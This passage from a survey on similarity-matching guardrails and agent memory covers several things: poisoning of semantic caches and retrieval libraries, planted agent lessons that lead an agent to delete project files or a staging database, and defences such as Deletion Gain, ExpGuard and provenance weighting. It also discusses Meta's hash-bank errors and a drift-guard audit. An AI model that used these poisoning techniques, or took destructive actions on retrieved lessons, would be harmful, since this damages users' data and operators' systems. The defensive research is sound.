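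Xu and colleagues tried several ways to prompt such a check. Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50% when the documentation was complete. Adding an instruction to the final request helped much more, though the best instruction depended on the documentation:

| Instruction added to the final request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
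| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the stored result and fix any error | 91% | 69% |

The position of the instruction also mattered. Putting the instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, lowered success to 29%. The agents followed it for the earlier task but ignored it for the final one.

Reading back the result was the more dependable method, but it took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was still valid. Reading back also comes too late for some actions. An agent can correct a calendar entry after reading it back, but reading back a deletion only confirms that the staging database is gone. The agent has to check before taking an irreversible action, for example by listing the services that use the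 database.

A monitor could also inspect the retrieved memories before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97% of the violations in the medical records and 98% in the university records. Its combined scores imply that only about half of its alarms were correct, so it would often block harmless memories or send them for review.

### Keeping critical facts in view

A search can't miss a fact that is always visible, and in InMind, keeping facts visible made a larger difference than any change of encoder. But every prompt then includes the whole profile, relevant or not, and a model has to rewrite the profile after each session. As the history grows, the profile's limited space holds a smaller share of the facts. A full profile also exposes more private information than a few retrieved notes would, which is one reason Li, Du and colleagues present theirs as a diagnostic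 test and don't recommend deploying it.

Visible memories can also mislead. When Xiang and colleagues placed a user's mistaken recollection before a factual question, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Visible notes go out of date like any others, and in the tests of changing services, out-of-date memory files in the system prompt lowered agents' performance by 27 percentage points.

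Someone therefore has to choose what the agent always sees. Existing systems often choose whatever is recent or frequently used, which would leave out an allergy mentioned once. The choice may be easier for safety lessons than for personal facts, because an operator can list the few actions that would be hard to undo. For the server agent, one permanent line could read "before removing anything, list what depends on it". The agent would see this line however the request was worded, but would have to spend a few minutes checking before each removal.

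## Adversarial tests of similarity matching

An attacker can deliberately cause the same kinds of mistakes that the agents in the last section made by accident, by manipulating either the input or the library of past cases. An attacker can disguise an input to resemble the wrong past case, so a dangerous request might get a verdict meant for harmless ones. An attacker can also add a poisoned case to the library, designed so that the search returns it where it doesn't belong.

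A disguised input usually affects only the request that carries it, but a poisoned case can affect every user whose request resembles it until someone removes the case from the library. The attacker doesn't always need access to the library, because many systems write new cases from users' requests or from documents an agent has read.

### Locality against collision resistance

A semantic cache is a simple example of the problem. It stores questions with a language model's answers and returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough, which saves the cost of running the model again. Amazon and Microsoft both offer semantic caching in their cloud services. Each stored question is a past case, and the cache reuses its answer without any further check.

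*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the embedding of a stored question as a fuzzy hash. An ordinary hash function turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length code. Two different inputs collide when they get the same code, and security systems rely on collisions being very hard to find. Designers therefore want an avalanche effect, where even the smallest change to the input changes much of the output. By one standard definition, flipping one input bit should flip each output bit with a probability of 50%.

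Unlike a scattering hash, a cache needs locality. The embeddings of "How tall is the Matterhorn?" and "What is the Matterhorn's height?" have to be close together, or the cache would save little work. But locality also means that small edits move an embedding by small amounts, so a near miss gives an attacker useful information, which it wouldn't with a scattering hash.

This makes the weakness a trade-off rather than a bug that someone could fix. Loosening the threshold gives more useful matches and more collisions, and tightening it reduces both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on wrong matches. If h is the probability that the cache returns a particular stored answer, and g is the share of incoming questions for which that answer would be right, then the share of its matches that are wrong is at least

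1 − g/h.

Suppose an answer is right for 2% of questions and the cache returns it for 3%. At least a third of those matches must then be wrong. If the cache returns it for only 1%, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. The bound follows from simple counting and involves no attacker, but it shows that a designer who pursues a high match rate can make wrong matches unavoidable.

Even ordinary traffic produces many wrong matches. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed three public collections of prompts through a cache with a small encoder and a cosine threshold of 0.90. Among chatbot prompts, 16% of the matches were valid, compared with 14% among search queries and 53% among classification tasks.

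Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that meaningless text can often have the same nearest neighbours as a real query.

However, the trade-off applies to one encoder at different thresholds and doesn't necessarily hold between encoders. A cache needs texts to be close when they have the same meaning, not whenever they look similar, so a better encoder could recognize more rewordings and also produce fewer collisions.

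### How much depends on the encoder

Some encoders manage both. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested eight encoders on reworded queries and on poisoned documents. For the second test, they added 50 poisoned documents to collections of millions, assuming an attacker with full access to the encoder. The table shows the percentage of new queries for which at least one poisoned document appeared in the top 20. Natural Questions and MS MARCO contain real search queries, while HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

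| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GTE was also the most consistently stable encoder when the researchers reworded the queries, so its resistance didn't come from being too strict. Contriever did worst with typos, which cut the quality of its top ten results on MS MARCO by about 42%, compared with 6–12% for GTE, Qwen3 and Linq. Synonyms caused losses of 22–27% for every encoder on the same collection. A safety filter that matches past cases could therefore miss an honest rewording of one.

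Part of Contriever's weakness comes from ranking by dot product, which gives a document with a longer vector a higher score for every query it roughly points toward. Cosine similarity removes that advantage.

The other causes are less clear. Across seven encoders, those whose embeddings leaned in a common direction, which favors hubs, tended to be less stable. On MS MARCO, the average cosine between random documents correlated at 0.91 with poisoning success. When the researchers trained a small Qwen3 encoder to spread its embeddings out, the average cosine on one collection fell from 0.80 to 0.14, but the encoder's stability under rewording didn't consistently improve. A high average cosine is therefore a warning sign that is easy to compute, but lowering it doesn't reliably make an encoder more stable. Larger size helped within the Qwen3 family, where poisoning on HotpotQA succeeded for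 25% of queries with the smallest model and 11% with the largest.

GTE's zeros show only that one poisoning method failed against it. Poisoned documents made for one encoder worked on another for fewer than 1% of queries, but the study didn't test attackers who first train a copy of the target encoder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that collisions did carry over between encoders in semantic caches, so I wouldn't rely on keeping the encoder secret.

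### A centroid filter and a trained classifier

The choice of encoder can also determine which of two simple filters works better. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, compared two ways to keep off-topic questions away from a Japanese chatbot about export controls. The centroid filter averages the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions and refuses any question whose cosine similarity to that average is too low. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones.

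The researchers added random export-control terms to 336 off-topic questions and measured how many each filter still refused. With five added terms, the percentages were:

| Encoder | Centroid | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese) | 19.6 | 56.6 |
| BERT (Japanese) | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 8.9 | 68.5 |
| bge-m3 | 28.6 | 70.2 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 100.0 | 51.5 |

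Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is more robust, but this holds for only one of the five encoders. With the other four, the trained classifier refused more.

The researchers explain the perfect score by saying that extra terms dilute a question and push it away from a tight cluster of on-topic ones. If so, the filter might also refuse an on-topic question that mentions several technical terms. They report only how many off-topic questions each filter refused, and a filter that refused everything would also score 100%.

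Changing the language caused less trouble. Both filters used only Japanese training data, and the researchers tested them on English translations of 34 off-topic questions. The SVM rejected at least 33 of the 34 with every encoder, while the centroid filter rejected between 27 and 34, depending on the encoder. The researchers did not test either filter against an attacker who deliberately chose terms to get past it.

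### Checking whether a stored answer is valid

Zhang, Yao and colleagues designed a defense for caches that accepts a match only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, rather than relying on the similarity between the two questions alone. In the attacks they study, a poisoned question combines a rewording of the target question with extra content that produces the wrong answer. The rewording makes the two questions match, and the extra content lowers their similarity only slightly.

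The defense therefore checks whether part of the stored question gets in the way of the match:

1. When the cache stores a question, it splits the text into pieces and embeds many shortened versions.
2. When a new question matches, it calculates the Deletion Gain, which is the highest cosine between the new question and any shortened version, minus the cosine with the full stored question.
3. If the gain exceeds a threshold, an Answer Check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer, for example by looking for words that appear in both but not in the new question.
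4. If both tests raise an alarm, the cache rejects the match and the language model answers the question afresh.

In one example, a stored question about a man's death contained a planted wrong year. Deleting the year raised the cosine from 0.974 to 0.996, a gain of 0.022, which exceeded the threshold of about 0.003. For a harmless rewording of a question about John Adams's wife, every deletion lowered the cosine. The Answer Check handles phrases such as "please tell me", whose deletion also raises the cosine but which are not reflected in the answer. It reduced the share of valid matches containing such phrases that the defense rejected from 48–94% to 6–13%.

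The researchers set each defense to reject about 5% of ordinary valid matches and tested it on about 2,400 poisoned entries of three kinds. The table shows the percentage each defense blocked.

| Defense | Fluent, normal length | Fluent, from templates | Conspicuous | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter cosine threshold | 24.0 | 37.2 | 95.5 | none |
| Secret text added before embedding | 37.5 | 61.4 | 100.0 | not given |
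| Partly regenerating the answer | 39.3 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 109 ms |
| Language model compares the questions | 72.3 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 0.02 ms |

A stricter threshold did little against fluent entries, as expected from the trade-off. The new defense also cut the end-to-end attack success rate from 30.0% to 0.6% for fluent entries of normal length and from 80.2% to 2.6% for entries made from templates.

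The method in the fourth row is close to a reranker, since a model reads both questions together. It did well for a method that needs no special preparation, though each match took over four seconds because the model voted ten times. Showing the model the stored answer as well made the results much worse. The model then flagged 30% of one set of harmless entries in all ten votes, so no setting could both catch attacks and stay within the 5% limit. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning turned off, and a stronger model might do better.

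Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that a better formula on the same two embeddings couldn't replace these checks, because no formula can recover what the encoder has discarded. In a test on fluent entries left out of training, a classifier using the embeddings of both questions blocked 61.5% of poisoned matches, while one using only the Deletion Gain and the two measures from the Answer Check blocked 96.7%. This supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because a more flexible classifier might extract more from the embeddings.

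They also prove that the Deletion Gain is positive if some shortened version lies closer to the hidden rewording than a certain margin. For one group of fluent entries, the median margin was 0.019. The version the search selected typically had a cosine of 0.994 with the rewording, or a distance of about 0.11. Unless another version was much closer, the proof doesn't cover these entries, so the evidence for the defense on them is its measured performance.

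This defense faced more adaptive testing than the others here. In one test, the attacker knew the rule and its thresholds and saw the Deletion Gain of each attempt. The defense reduced the attack success rate from 26.2% to 2.5%. But the attacker had only two rounds, and matching entries passed the check more often in the second (22%) than in the first (16%), so a longer attack might succeed more often. When the attacker also knew the victim's exact question, the defense reduced the success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%.

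The defense is much weaker against mismatches that no attacker planted. Judging by the reported figures, in the replay of real prompts it rejected about 35% of the invalid matches among chatbot prompts, 9% among classification tasks and 3% among search queries. The defense detects planted text and isn't a general test of whether a past case applies. It also requires the stored key to include everything the attacker wrote, so a cache that compares only the last message of a conversation would undermine it.

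### Guarding an agent's lessons

An agent's lessons are harder to check than cached answers because a lesson's effect depends on the task. In an example from *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026), an agent reads an unverified note that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace, and turns it into a lesson. When a user later asks the agent to remove only temporary files, the search returns the lesson because the topic matches, and the agent deletes project files too.

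ExpGuard leaves the similarity search as it is and assesses each lesson before the agent sees it. To do this, it keeps a record of where the lesson came from (its provenance). A graph links the lesson to the actions that supported it, the results of those actions, the files they read or changed, and the current task. A neural network uses this graph to estimate the risk that the lesson will help an attack succeed and the risk that it will make the legitimate task fail. The second estimate could also catch some wrong lessons that no attacker planted.

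To produce the training labels, the researchers run the agent twice from the same starting point, once with the original lesson and once with a version whose instructions they have neutralized. If the attack succeeds only with the original, the lesson gets a positive label for attack risk. If the task succeeds only with the neutralized version, the original lesson gets a positive label for task failure. Because the labels depend on a lesson's effects, two lessons with similar wording can get different labels.

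When either estimated risk reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard assesses the new version. If the lesson still looks risky after several rewrites, ExpGuard withholds it.

In tests with three agent models and three benchmarks, ExpGuard found 69–76% of risky lessons while flagging 10% of harmless ones. A classifier that saw only each lesson's text found 41–61%. Because risky lessons were rare, about two-fifths to two-thirds of ExpGuard's alarms would have been false. False alarms matter less here than in a filter that blocks, because they usually lead to a rewrite.

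When the researchers shuffled the links between past events, ExpGuard kept more than half of its advantage over the text-only classifier, so having the extra evidence helped more than knowing how the events were connected.

They then attacked working agents in three ways, in three task environments. The table gives averages over the nine combinations.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Added time per task |
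|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 31.5% | none |
| PIGuard, a classifier for injected instructions | 40.5% | 44.2% | 0.7 s |
| Language model that audits and rewrites | 26.8% | 57.0% | 24.3 s |
| A-MemGuard, which compares related memories | 20.0% | 59.6% | 13.2 s |
| ExpGuard | 15.1% | 65.6% | 9.7 s |

ExpGuard did best in all nine combinations, but A-MemGuard, an earlier defense, achieved most of the same reduction without training on paired runs. The comparison also included no agents with clean libraries, so it doesn't show how much useful advice the rewriting removes.

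ExpGuard's risk threshold needs careful tuning. Agents completed the most tasks when ExpGuard intervened at an estimated risk of 8–9%. A threshold of zero stopped every attack, but agents completed only 11–13% of their tasks because ExpGuard withheld every lesson.

Chen, Pan and colleagues adapted two of the three attacks from earlier research to these environments. They don't report an attack tuned to evade ExpGuard itself, so its results are less certain than those for the cache defense, where attackers could respond to the detector's scores.

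### Provenance rules and rerankers

A simpler use of provenance is to give unvetted cases less weight. Choi and colleagues tested this on Membrane, the guardrail whose cells pair a condition for blocking with one for allowing. One attacker controlled the feedback that Membrane learns from, and a stronger one wrote cells directly into the library. Each tried to make Membrane refuse harmless requests and, in separate runs, allow harmful ones. The table shows the results when poisoned cells were added at a rate of 20%.

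| Condition | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Poisoning through feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct writing | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, with unvetted cells down-weighted | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Poisoning caused many false refusals but hardly any missed harms. Class-RAG showed the same asymmetry when researchers swapped its labels. Choi and colleagues attribute Membrane's resistance to the guard treating the cells as context it doesn't have to follow. A guardrail that copies the nearest verdict would lack this protection.

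Across the tests, the reranker removed only 33–44% of the poisoned cells that the search returned. A poisoned case can apply to a request and still carry the wrong verdict.

The provenance rule worked much better, and the search returned no poisoned cells. The rule multiplies each cell's similarity score by 1 if the cell is vetted and by 0.1 if it is not. Membrane's scores run from 0 to 1, and a cell with a cosine of zero gets 0.5. An unvetted cell that matches perfectly therefore scores 0.1, lower than nearly any vetted cell, even an irrelevant one. In practice, the rule excludes unvetted cells whenever the library has enough vetted ones to fill the shortlist.

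The ban would also delay good lessons. Membrane has to use fresh cells quickly to learn from a new attack as it arrives, and it couldn't do so while those cells waited for approval. Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and writes cells to exploit the conditions for allowing requests. They leave that threat to access control and monitoring.

If the server agent wrote lesson B at night after a real outage, the rule would give it the same low weight as a planted lesson until an engineer approved it. In the meantime, the agent could still retrieve lesson A and delete the staging database. An operator could shorten this delay for lessons about irreversible actions by vetting them first.

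## Records from deployed matching systems

Social media companies reuse past decisions on a much larger scale than the guardrails and agents in these experiments do. When a reviewer at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, finds that an image breaks the rules, the company can add the image to a matching bank. The bank is a case library, and Meta can set it to delete every matching post without human review.

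### How an image becomes a string of bits

Companies often match images by perceptual hashing, which turns each image into a short string of ones and zeros. Unlike an ordinary hash, it gives similar images similar strings. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a guide from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple version that produces 25 bits by giving each part of a picture a one or a zero, depending on whether that part is brighter or darker than average. If compressing the picture flips two bits, the copy's string differs from the original's in two positions, which is a Hamming distance of 2.

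Meta's PDQ converts an image into a 256-bit hash. It shrinks the image by averaging small areas, then breaks the result into 256 wave patterns, from broad gradients to finer detail. Each bit is 1 if its pattern's value is above the median of all 256, and 0 otherwise. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Facebook, 2019) announced PDQ's public release and described it as one of several tools the company used to detect harmful content. Facebook's published guidance recommends treating two images as a match if at most 31 of the 256 bits differ.

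That threshold leaves a wide margin against chance matches. Since the median splits the values in half, each hash has about 128 ones. If their positions were random, two unrelated images would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 31 would then be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real images share features, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so chance matches are more likely than this calculation suggests.

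PDQ measures surface similarity by design. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* includes a diagram from PDQ's design document that classifies it as "syntactic" matching, as opposed to the "semantic" matching of machine-learning models. A new drawing of a scene would probably not match an earlier drawing of it. Copies of the same drawing would match whether their captions praised or condemned the scene, because the hash doesn't include the caption.

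### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an entry in an image bank covering criminal organizations. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal for a different reason, saying the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence.

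The case then went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. Once the Board selected the case, Meta decided that the cartoon broke neither rule and restored it, about a month after removing it. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that a reviewer had put the image in the bank by mistake, which led Meta to remove other people's copies too. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%).

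Meta's reviewers correctly restored 210 posts on appeal, but each time the image stayed in the bank. Some users also received strikes or lost access to features, and Meta reversed these penalties only after the Board took the case.

Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this bank, but that helps less if the same picture misleads both. An alert about the run of successful appeals reached Meta's engineers around the time of the user's removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the team responsible.

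### A wrong verdict and a metric that worked

The metric matched the right images, but the stored verdict was wrong. The removed posts contained the same cartoon as the bank, so a stricter threshold would have made little difference. A hash that recognized more altered copies could have extended the mistake to them. (The Board didn't identify the hash function, so this bank may not have used PDQ.) Xiong and colleagues found the same with agents, where more close matches led to worse results if the library contained errors.

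If the metric had instead matched the cartoon to a different image that did break the rules, Meta could have tightened the threshold. An operator therefore needs to know which fault occurred before changing anything. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes a tool that some teams were developing to distinguish false matches by the algorithm from wrong entries by reviewers.

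The Board made three recommendations, and Meta accepted them only in part:

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Reassess entries that lead to many appeals and many successful ones | Partly accepted, with gradual changes that depend on the bank |
| Limit the time between flagging a wrong entry and removing it | Accepted as a goal, with separate standards for each bank |
| Publish the rate of wrong entries for each policy | Declined |

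In response to the first recommendation, Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a group of matching posts after a few successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals, so that someone can review the entry again. With 210 successes in 215 appeals, such a rule should have paused the cartoon's removal early. Meta can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents later removals. Membrane, the guardrail with paired conditions, has similar exemptions, but they protect a general type of request instead of one image.

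Meta declined to publish error rates because figures for individual banks could confuse people without more context, and because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. The cartoon case partly supports the second reason, since appeals corrected most of the removals that users challenged. But appeals helped only the people who filed them, and the user whose case reached the Board had appealed and lost.

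### What appeals leave out

Every removal of this cartoon was a mistake under these rules, including the five that reviewers upheld on appeal, so the error rate for this entry was 100%. The 98% figure doesn't measure errors in the bank's other entries, so it isn't the bank's error rate. Even for a whole bank, the share of successful appeals could be higher or lower than the share of wrong removals, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

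Meta didn't allow the Board to publish the number of copies removed, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board said only that the number was significant. In a public comment on the case, CDT (2022), a US digital rights organization, noted that Meta disclosed little about the bank. It was unclear, for example, whether the bank included hashes from a counterterrorism database that Meta shares with other companies. A wrong entry in a shared database could lead to removals on several platforms.

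Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful images that the system missed, because those posts stay up. User reports can expose some of them, but only if someone reviews the reports. In the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image and added it to a matching bank only after the Board selected the case, so until then the bank had no entry for any similarity metric to match.

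To estimate how often a bank misses harmful images, a company would need people to label a random sample of the posts it left up. The sample would have to be large if harmful posts were rare.

### Filters that match an operator's examples

Companies now sell filters that apply the same idea to text by comparing embeddings. Two of them, API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* and Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, run in gateways, which are programs that pass requests between an application and a language model. Both let an operator list examples to block and examples to allow. They block a request that matches a blocked example, even if it also matches an allowed one. If the operator has listed allowed examples, a request must also resemble one of them to pass.

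Microsoft's version is for incidents in which a new kind of harmful content starts to spread. *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* describes how the operator names an incident, adds a few sample texts or images, and deploys the filter. The text filter combines embedding search with a small classifier. A new filter takes about an hour to deploy for text and a few minutes for images. The fourth filter is NVIDIA's setting for labeling messages by embeddings alone, which *Guardrails Configuration* documents for an older version.

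| Product | What it compares | Threshold | Calibration requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| API7 | Each message separately with the operator's examples | No default for new filters | Score samples, then log real requests before blocking any |
| Kong | By default, the latest user message with the operator's examples | Chosen by the operator | Log matches without blocking and look for false refusals |
| Microsoft | Text or images with samples from an incident | No setting in the documented calls | None described |
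| NVIDIA | A user's message with example messages | 0.75 in an older version | Raise it to 0.8 if there are false positives |

NVIDIA says suitable values depend on the model. The current version, documented in NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*, leaves this setting off and its threshold empty.

The choice of text to compare also matters. If a user discusses the staging database for several messages and then writes "yes, delete it", Kong's default compares only those last three words with the examples. If the whole conversation were compared instead, unrelated history could lower the score of a short violation, so API7 scores messages separately. Separate scoring can cause false refusals when there is a list of allowed topics, since a message like "ok, thanks" may resemble none of them.

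API7 sets no default threshold because scores vary so much between encoders. Its *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports tests of five encoders on requests about subjects such as weapons, drugs and private data. For each encoder, API7 chose the lowest threshold that refused at most 5% of 40 harmless requests. The table shows the English results.

| Encoder | Highest score of an unrelated harmless request | Chosen threshold | Harmful requests in unrelated words that it caught |
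|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.43 | 40% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.47 | 20% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.63 | 20% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.61 | 13% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.67 | 73% |

A threshold of 0.47 suits text-embedding-3-small, but with bge-m3 or Gemini's encoder it would block at least one request unrelated to the listed examples. All five encoders caught every close paraphrase of an example, but four missed most requests with the same goal as an example but different wording (last column).

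The vendor ran this test and based each percentage in the last column on only 15 harmful requests, so the test is weak evidence of how well the product works. It does explain the product's design, and API7 has little reason to exaggerate its filter's weaknesses. API7 advises operators not to rely on the filter alone for an important policy.

It can even be unclear whether a higher threshold makes matching stricter or looser. An older guide from Kong defines the threshold as the largest cosine distance that counts as a match, so a higher value allows looser matches, but it later describes a higher threshold as stricter. Under the first definition, an operator who chose 0.8 to make a blocking rule strict would block anything with a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. In API7's test, an unrelated harmless request scored above 0.2 with text-embedding-3-small, the encoder in Kong's *Only deny messages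 about a specific topic*.

If one of these filters logs only matches and its threshold is slightly too high to match any harmful request, its log will be empty, just as if the filter had never run. API7 therefore records a score for every request that the filter successfully screens. A score doesn't show whether the request was harmful, and the score record leaves out the request's text, so someone has to find and label the requests before calculating an error rate.

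A filter can also fail without anyone noticing. Before version 1.0.0 of API7's gateway, a filter whose threshold was explicitly set to an empty value didn't load and screened nothing, while the dashboard showed it as active. Correcting the value could suddenly make the filter start screening again, so API7 asks operators to disable such a filter and test it first.

### A railway assistant that rejects distant questions

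*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about European train control specifications. Its library contains passages from the specifications rather than past cases, but its guardrail uses similarity much as a novelty alarm does.

The assistant usually retrieves three passages for each question and averages their cosine similarities to it. If the average is below 0.3, the system rejects the question. After the language model writes an answer, the system compares the answer with the passages and rejects the answer if the average similarity is below 0.5. The developers chose both thresholds after testing.

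Averaging can cause false refusals even when the search finds the right passage. If one passage answers the question and has a cosine of 0.6 while the other two have cosines of 0.1, the average is 0.27 and the system rejects the question. Three loosely related passages at 0.35 each would pass. Using the highest score would avoid these false refusals, but a single misleading passage could then make the system accept a question it should reject.

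The search uses the encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1, which its developers trained to compare texts by dot product. If the guardrail also uses this encoder, it applies cosine thresholds to embeddings trained for dot product, which is the mismatch Steck and colleagues studied.

Five engineers tested the first release with 108 questions and reported that the refusal message sometimes appeared when it shouldn't have. They reported an improvement after the second release. By then, the developers had added keyword search and removed an instruction telling the language model to refuse questions unrelated to railways. Either change could explain the improvement, and Russo and colleagues don't report how many refusals were wrong in either round.

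On a scale of 1 to 4, the assistant's answers received an average rating of 2.69 in the second round and 3.21 in the third. The reported average for the first round is 1.25, but the reported percentages imply about 2.2, so the early improvement was smaller than it appears. These ratings combine the effects of the guardrail, the search and the language model, and the language model also changed before the third round.

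Wrong answers still got through. In the second round, the assistant was more likely to make things up when the retrieved passages were partly or completely unrelated to the question. The first check should catch such passages, but some evidently scored high enough to pass. The specifications are all about train control and share much of their vocabulary, so a passage can be close to an engineer's question without containing the answer.

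## Audits of similarity scores

Audits test whether a similarity score tracks the decision a system has to make, such as whether a past verdict is right for a new request, or something that often accompanies that decision, such as topic, length or wording.

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not merely track something other than what it is meant to measure. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social qualities such as bias, and found that none fully demonstrated discriminant validity. They also tested an embedding-based score for gratitude. Word-based measures of topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained about 2%. The 78% overstates the problem, because "thanks" counts as a topic word and is also the clearest sign of gratitude. Adding the score to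 the measures of topic, length and style also improved predictions of people's own labels, raising the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.983.

A safety check needs a harder test, because the dangerous cases may be the ones where similar wording is a poor guide to whether the same decision applies. Frias ran such a test in August 2026.

### A drift guard that approved everything

Frias audited checks that embed two texts, compute their cosine similarity and act when the score crosses a fixed threshold. The main example is a drift guard from a production agent system, which should raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. Comparing two texts is simpler than choosing among hundreds of past cases, but both tasks require judging whether a decision about one text still holds for another.

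The guard raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 faithful rewrites, and it raised an alarm for none of them. One edit changed "withhold" to "administer" for participants with chest tightness, which produced the pair of opposite trial-drug instructions with a cosine of 0.9608. The lowest cosine for any harmful edit was 0.832.

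A stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed the guard, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the middle of the range for harmful edits. Frias measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful edits flagged and the share of faithful rewrites passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Even thresholds tuned on the test texts reached only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second.

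The table shows the guard's AUROC for telling four kinds of harmful edit from faithful rewrites.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

All the values are below 0.5, so harmful edits tended to look more faithful than the faithful rewrites. Negation is the usual example of what embeddings miss, but it wasn't the worst case. This guard would almost certainly approve changing "must" to "should" in "the agent must list what depends on a resource".

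The edits were made for testing and don't come from the system's logs, so the result doesn't measure how often the guard misses edits in everyday use. If the 56 edits were a random sample of their kind, catching none of them would mean, with 95% confidence, that the guard catches at most about 5% of such edits.

### How wording gets confused with meaning

Changing one word is usually enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly every word. Of all the words in either text, a typical reversal in Frias's texts shared 72% with the original, and a full restatement shared 6%. A score that measured only wording would therefore rate reversals as closer to the original than restatements are.

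Encoders score very poorly on pairs like these. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, for a total of 18 tests. The AUROC for telling same decisions from opposite ones was exactly 0 in 13 tests and at most 0.04 in the rest. These scores could mean that embeddings can't represent negation, or they could result from the difference in wording, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

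Frias therefore crossed the decision with the wording. Each original instruction gets four variants, as in this invented example for "Do not delete the database while a service reads from it":

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Do not delete the database if a service reads from it. | Leave it in place for as long as anything depends on its data. |
| Opposite decision | Delete the database while a service reads from it. | Go ahead and drop it, even though other systems need its data. |

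Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether the score responds to the decision when shared wording is roughly equal. Comparing the columns within a row shows how strongly the score responds to wording. Each of the two tasks had ten originals, for 80 pairs in all, and Frias balanced the word overlap for each original without consulting any encoder.

With wording balanced, the AUROC for the decision ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across the nine configurations, with a median of about 0.73 on each task. When comparing only complete reversals with closely worded paraphrases, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. The belief that embeddings can't represent negation therefore comes partly from how people build the tests. But the configuration that the drift guard uses scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than chance. All nine configurations also separated close from distant wording almost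 perfectly, at 0.975 or more, so wording still dominates the score even when an encoder captures some information about the decision.

The artifact affects judgments about encoders much more than judgments about the guard. In deployment, too, harmful changes to an instruction are often small and honest rewrites are often large, so the guard faces the same unfavorable mixture. The mistake is also easy to make, and Frias twice had to withdraw headline conclusions drawn from unbalanced comparisons.

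### Shipped thresholds and failed repairs

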